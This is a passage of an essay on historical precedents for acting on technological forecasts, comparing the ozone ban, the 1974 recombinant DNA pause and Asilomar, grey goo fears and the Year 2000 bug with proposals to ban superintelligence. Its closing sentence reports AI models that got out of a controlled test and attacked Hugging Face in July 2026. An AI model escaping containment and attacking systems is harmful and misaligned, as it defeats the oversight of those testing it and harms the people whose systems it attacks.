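The ozone case is a better precedent than nuclear weapons for acting on a forecast. In 1978, as with superintelligence now, nobody had experienced the harm, and the argument rested on a mechanism that most people couldn't check. But people already knew about sunburn and skin cancer, so they could easily understand what ozone loss would do to them, while they have no everyday equivalent for losing control of AI.

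Scientists could also compare their forecasts with measurements. They had measured ozone over Antarctica since the 1950s, so they could tell when it fell. For AI, METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is a warning sign of a sort. But no instrument measures loss of control, and two experts can disagree about whether the same test result is alarming.

Compliance with the CFC ban was unusually easy to verify because CFCs end up in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Foreign monitoring stations couldn't detect a secret AI project by sampling the air, although its use of chips and electricity might reveal it.

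One of the more encouraging similarities is that a few companies made most CFCs, just as a few now train the most advanced AI models. But CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, while AI is nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

The biggest problem with the ozone comparison is that some uses of superintelligence have no substitute. The damage to the ozone layer had nothing to do with why people bought hairspray, so chemists could replace the harmful chemicals and keep the product. Narrow AI systems might similarly provide many of the medical benefits people hope to get from superintelligence. But a company or government that wants to outthink all its rivals wants the ability that makes superintelligence dangerous, and no safer product offers it.

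## Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and the Year 2000 bug

Engineered bacteria, self-copying nanomachines and software that stored years as two digits alarmed experts between the 1970s and the 1990s, but none of them caused the catastrophe some people feared. Biologists restricted their riskiest experiments until they knew more. Most scientists came to reject the idea that nanomachines could devour the planet, and regulators turned to the more immediate problem of toxic particles. Programmers repaired much of the world's software before 2000, and when few serious failures followed, many people concluded that the repairs had been unnecessary.

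### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources. By early 1974 biologists had put frog genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and the bacteria copied the frog genes along with their own. Some biologists worried that bacteria carrying tumor virus genes might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of colleagues at MIT, including James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure. Their open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science* on July 26. According to Time's *Doomsday*, they asked researchers to hold off on experiments that involved animal tumor viruses or could make bacteria more toxic or drug-resistant. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies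 and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the pause.

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California from February 24 to 27, 1975, along with some lawyers and journalists. The scientists replaced the pause with rules that matched precautions to the estimated risk. These precautions included physical containment, such as sealed cabinets, and biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed that nobody should do the most dangerous experiments yet. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the U.S. government's main funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this model, with four levels of physical containment from P1 to P4.

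The pause lasted about seven months, slightly longer than the one the 2023 open letter requested from AI labs. The biologists had an easier task because leading researchers were asking their own colleagues to postpone a few kinds of experiment, and nobody was selling a product yet. Genentech, the first major company in the field, did not open until 1976. The NIH could also withhold grants from scientists who broke its guidelines. It had no such power over private companies, but they followed the guidelines voluntarily.

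### The dispute in Cambridge

Harvard planned a P3 laboratory for this research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to ban the work, and the city council held public hearings in June and July 1976. In MIT's recording of the first hearing, *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Vellucci tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople who didn't know the scientists' abbreviations.

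The council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended it by four months. It also asked for a citizens' review board. The city manager chose residents such as a nurse, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, rather than filling the board with supporters and opponents of the research.

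The board heard 75 hours of testimony and in January 1977 unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's (The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*). In February Vellucci proposed a complete ban. It failed, and he then joined the rest of the council in voting for nearly all of the board's recommendations. Cambridge Day calls the result the country's first local law on genetic experiments and credits the debate with leading to the city's biotechnology boom. That credit is probably too generous, since Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway, but the law clearly didn't drive the industry away.

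Harvard then lobbied Congress for federal control of the rules, largely because of its trouble with the city of Cambridge (The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*). Leading the Future wants similar federal control of AI rules. Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA, so the NIH guidelines remained the main national rules.

### What Asilomar left out

Critics have long objected that Asilomar kept a public question among experts. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy praised the scientists for considering the consequences of their work, but complained that they were "making public policy" and doing it "in private". Even *Reconsidering Asilomar*, Russo's fairly friendly account, describes the participants as an elite group.

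The organizers had also narrowed the agenda to laboratory accidents, a problem biologists could solve with better safety cabinets and weaker bacteria, and set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans. Today's AI companies could similarly hold a conference on how to build superintelligence safely without discussing whether anyone should build it.

The Cambridge board's conclusion supports part of the scientists' case, because ordinary residents who heard both sides at length ended up almost agreeing with the experts. But they also considered only whether the research was safe, so their agreement doesn't show that the public would have accepted everything that came later.

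### Relaxing the rules

The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Researchers had found that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. In one set of tests, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Companies were also eager to proceed, and in 1982 the government approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

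Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter and thought the danger had been exaggerated. In hindsight, the rules were stricter than necessary, at least for the common experiments. But scientists learned that partly by doing the worrying experiments in secure laboratories, and the delay did little harm. The system resembled mandatory standards, because work continued under conditions that officials could loosen as evidence came in. The permanent ban in the Sanders-Casar bill has no comparable way to loosen restrictions if the evidence is reassuring.

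### From grey goo to nanoparticles

Nanotechnology is engineering on the scale of atoms and molecules. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He considered a case in which each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one machine would become about 69 billion. In less than two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, though Drexler said they would run out of raw material first. Runaway machines that consumed living things for material became known as "grey goo".

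The idea reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were uniquely dangerous because their products could copy themselves, and that people should give up some lines of research. According to Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* (2003), the next round of alarm seems to have started with Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, about a swarm of nanorobots. Then Prince Charles spoke about nanotechnology, and newspapers ran banner headlines about grey goo. Scientists feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops.

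Chemists objected on technical grounds. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon, argued that a machine couldn't pick up and place individual atoms because its fingers would also be made of atoms, which would make them too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that his designs didn't need such fingers, and that cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins. The two never agreed, but in 2004 Drexler wrote that molecular factories wouldn't need to copy themselves, and said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

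The British government had asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology in 2003. Their working group reported in July 2004 and dealt with grey goo in an appendix, finding no sign that anyone could build self-copying machines in the foreseeable future. It was much more concerned about manufactured nanoparticles, which companies were already putting into sunscreens. A material can be harmless in bulk but toxic as tiny particles, because the particles have far more surface for their weight and can get into places that larger ones can't. The group recommended treating nanoparticles as new chemicals, listing them on product labels and keeping them out of the environment as far as possible until researchers knew more.

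Corporate Watch (2004), which campaigns against corporate power, suspected that the science minister had commissioned the study to "park" the controversy, but said the findings had vindicated the critics. Later research supported the concern about particles. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues injected carbon nanotubes into mice and found that long ones caused the same kind of inflammation as asbestos. The European Union now requires cosmetics companies to label nanomaterials.

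In this case, alarm about a speculative danger seems to have drawn attention to a present one, the opposite of what the distraction thesis predicts. Toxicologists were already studying fine particles, so they might have raised the problem anyway, but the headlines about grey goo made it harder for the government to ignore.

### Nordmann's "if and then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought ethicists were still spending too much time on imaginary nanotechnology. In *If and Then* (2007), he describes a common pattern in their arguments. Someone first says, for example, that *if* medicine could stop aging, withholding the treatment might amount to murder. People then debate whether it would be murder, and gradually forget that the treatment is hypothetical. By the end, anyone who doubts that the research will work seems to be letting people die.

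Nordmann objects that this makes an unlikely future look inevitable and uses up scarce ethical concern. He also argues that people today can't sensibly judge beings whose minds and bodies would be radically unlike their own. He contrasts these debates with the one about global warming, in which the public first asked whether the trend was real and whether anyone could stop it, and nobody was calling for an ethics of life underwater.

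One of Nordmann's examples was AI. In 2006 Nick Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI was "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann complained that Bostrom was asking people to prepare for something merely because nobody could rule it out, and compared this to creationists' demand for absolute proof of evolution.

The example looks weaker now. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, Seth Lazar describes AI as on a path to human-like breadth, with some abilities already clearly superhuman. Brain implants, another of Nordmann's targets, have also progressed further than he expected. In 2006, paralyzed patients could use one to spell out about five letters a minute, up from far less in 2002, and participants at a workshop had suggested that the same rate of progress might bring them to the speed of natural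 speech by 2020. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had reached 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The forecast was too optimistic, but it was a better guide than Nordmann's doubts. Immortality still looks about as remote as it did in 2007.

Other philosophers replied that the size of a possible harm matters as well as its likelihood. A 1 percent chance of killing a million people means 10,000 expected deaths, ten times as many as a certainty of killing 1,000. Ignoring everything improbable would also leave ethicists with nothing to say until a technology was hard to change. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation lets people raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask.

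Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, answered that this overlooks how speculation takes attention away from existing technologies. Ethicists discussed machines that could read thoughts but mostly neglected deep-brain stimulation, which doctors were already using to treat Parkinson's disease and which can change a patient's mood or even personality. Nordmann and Rip wanted "reality checks" on predictions before anyone based an ethical debate on them.

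Lazar accepts much of this criticism but tries to keep the benefits of looking ahead. He would consider only plausible extensions of existing AI, in a society much like today's, and look for particular hazards instead of predicting how everything will turn out. He criticizes much of the theory of existential risk for assuming that a technology determines what happens regardless of what people do. He also points out that nobody can adjust the design of a purely hypothetical system, so the only way to intervene is to stop the research. Supporters of a ban would presumably agree and give this as their reason for wanting one.

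Nordmann himself suggested judging whether an extrapolation is reasonable by checking whether somebody is already funding research based on it. Superintelligence now passes that test. Several companies say they are trying to build it and have raised enormous sums to do so. This doesn't show that they will succeed or that the result would be dangerous, but critics can no longer dismiss the subject as mere philosophical speculation.

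### When balanced information divides people

People who knew about nanotechnology in the early 2000s tended to like it, so some researchers expected public support to grow as more people learned about it. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this in December 2006 with 1,862 Americans (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008, *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*). About 1,500 read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as better treatments and cheaper energy, and one on possible risks, such as harmful particles and invisible surveillance devices.

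Everyone then rated the expected risks against the benefits on a scale from 1 (risks much greater) to 4 (benefits much greater). The researchers also measured two kinds of cultural values. Hierarchs are comfortable with differences in rank and authority, while egalitarians want more equality. Individualists want people and markets left alone, while communitarians put more weight on the needs of society.

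| Group | Definition only | Balanced information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 | +0.08 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 | −0.09 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 | +0.11 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 | −0.16 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

The information made no difference on average, because people with different values moved in opposite directions. The gap between individualists and communitarians was 0.08 points without the information and 0.19 points in the opposite direction with it. The researchers' explanation is that individualists doubt technological risks because accepting them would justify restrictions on business, while communitarians and egalitarians already distrust business and find such risks easier to believe.

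This pattern fits the theory, but "polarized" is a strong word for it. The shifts were small on a four-point scale, and all four groups in the table still leaned slightly toward seeing more benefits. Only about 350 people got the extra information, and the split between hierarchs and egalitarians was not statistically significant.

The study is more convincing about why informed people liked nanotechnology. Among those who had heard at least something about it, 81 percent expected more benefits than risks, compared with 47 percent of the rest. But the informed group was also less worried about mad cow disease, pornography and gay marriage, which reading about nanotechnology can't explain. People who worry less about risks in general were probably more inclined to read about nanotechnology.

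*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes a second experiment, in which the team attributed arguments about nanotechnology to fictional experts. People tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, whichever position that expert took. When they saw experts with values like their own on both sides, the cultural groups moved closer together. Party cues work similarly, which gives campaigners against superintelligence a reason to feature both Bannon and Sanders.

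In a third experiment, people who were told that nanotechnology could clean arsenic out of groundwater or protect against biological weapons thought it was riskier, apparently because their anxiety about those threats spread to the technology. AI companies that promise protection from AI-designed viruses might likewise make people think AI is riskier.

Kahan and Rejeski warned that nanotechnology was "poised" to become as divisive as nuclear power, but it never did. Most Americans still hardly think about it, and neither party made it an issue. The experiments showed that information could divide people, but apparently that wasn't enough without politicians and campaigners to keep the argument going. Many politicians and campaigners are already arguing about AI.

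### The Year 2000 bug

For decades programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits. A program that used these to calculate ages would list someone born in 1940 as 59 in 1999 (99 − 40) and −40 in 2000 (00 − 40). Some errors appeared before 2000. In 1992 a school system in Minnesota invited 104-year-old Mary Bandar to kindergarten because her birth year was stored as "88". In the late 1990s card machines in some shops rejected credit cards that were due to expire in 2000.

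Estimates of the worldwide cost of Year 2000 repairs ranged from about $300 billion to $600 billion. Programmers searched old software for dates, rewrote it, and tested it by setting computers' clocks forward. Meanwhile, some commentators predicted long blackouts and economic collapse, and some families stockpiled food.

The Year 2000 bug caused little disruption on January 1, 2000. A ground station for American spy satellites stopped working for several hours, and a few nuclear plants in Japan had minor faults in monitoring equipment. In one of the worst known failures, which went unnoticed until May, a laboratory computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down syndrome.

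Many people decided that the Year 2000 bug had been a hoax, although the quiet New Year was almost no evidence of that. The night would probably have been quiet whether the repairs had worked or had never been needed. Suppose someone had thought beforehand that the repairs were equally likely to be needed or unnecessary, and that, if needed, good repairs had a 90 percent chance of preventing serious trouble. After a quiet night, that person should lower the chance that the repairs were needed only from 50 percent to about 47 percent (0.45 ÷ 0.95).

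Systems that nobody repaired are much better evidence of whether the Year 2000 repairs were needed. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries such as Italy and South Korea started late and spent much less than the United States, but had few problems. Many small businesses and American schools also did little and had no serious trouble. Quiggin concluded that much of the effort was unnecessary, and that fixing systems as they failed would often have been cheaper.

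The comparison is somewhat unfair to the countries that spent more. Countries that started late often relied less on old computers, and they could install software that American companies had already corrected and concentrate on the systems that others had found most vulnerable. A bank that miscalculated interest on millions of accounts might have found it harder to recover than a small business that misdated its invoices for a week.

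Programmers also knew that many of the faults were real because they had seen them when they set computer clocks forward. Most likely, banks, utilities and governments needed to repair their main systems, many organizations spent too much on minor ones, and the predictions of collapse were wrong. People who call the bug a hoax and people who call the repair effort a triumph are both partly right.

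Lazar gives an example of the same problem in AI. Researchers warned that machine learning could make biased decisions about people, and the harm has so far been smaller than readers of their work might have feared. He argues that this is partly because the researchers found the biases early, developed ways to reduce them and discouraged companies from using the worst systems. If a pause on superintelligence worked, its supporters would have even more trouble proving it, because they couldn't observe what would have happened without one.

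### What a handful of cases can teach

Both sides in the AI debate use history selectively. Because they already know how past warnings turned out, each can list cases that support its conclusion. Opponents of a ban can cite grey goo, the Year 2000 bug and Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Supporters can cite the ozone layer, or leaded gasoline, which public health experts warned about in 1925 but American drivers could still buy 70 years later.

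Even the label "false alarm" is unreliable. For a 2013 volume from the European Environment Agency, which favors precaution, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and judged that only four clearly were. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists were still debating it. Skeptics may want to check those judgments, but critics had evidently dismissed the dangers too quickly.

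Nuclear weapons, ozone loss, engineered bacteria, nanotechnology and the Year 2000 bug have not destroyed civilization, but five cases would be too few to rule out a very high risk even if they had been picked at random. If 45 percent of such dangers ended in disaster, all five would still turn out well about one time in 20 (0.55^5). A longer list wouldn't help much in estimating the risk of extinction, because survivors would find no human extinction in their history however large the danger had been.

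A fairer study would start with the warnings instead of the outcomes. Researchers could collect every technological danger that scientists raised in a leading journal in, say, 1975, then find out what happened to each. That would give a rough idea of how often such warnings come true, though the rate probably wouldn't apply to a technology as unusual as superintelligence.

Scientists paused promising research in 1974, and that one case is enough to refute the claim that they never will. It doesn't show that AI companies would do the same, because the reasons the pause worked may not apply to them. Biologists could study the danger safely by using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, whereas the AI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got out of a controlled test.
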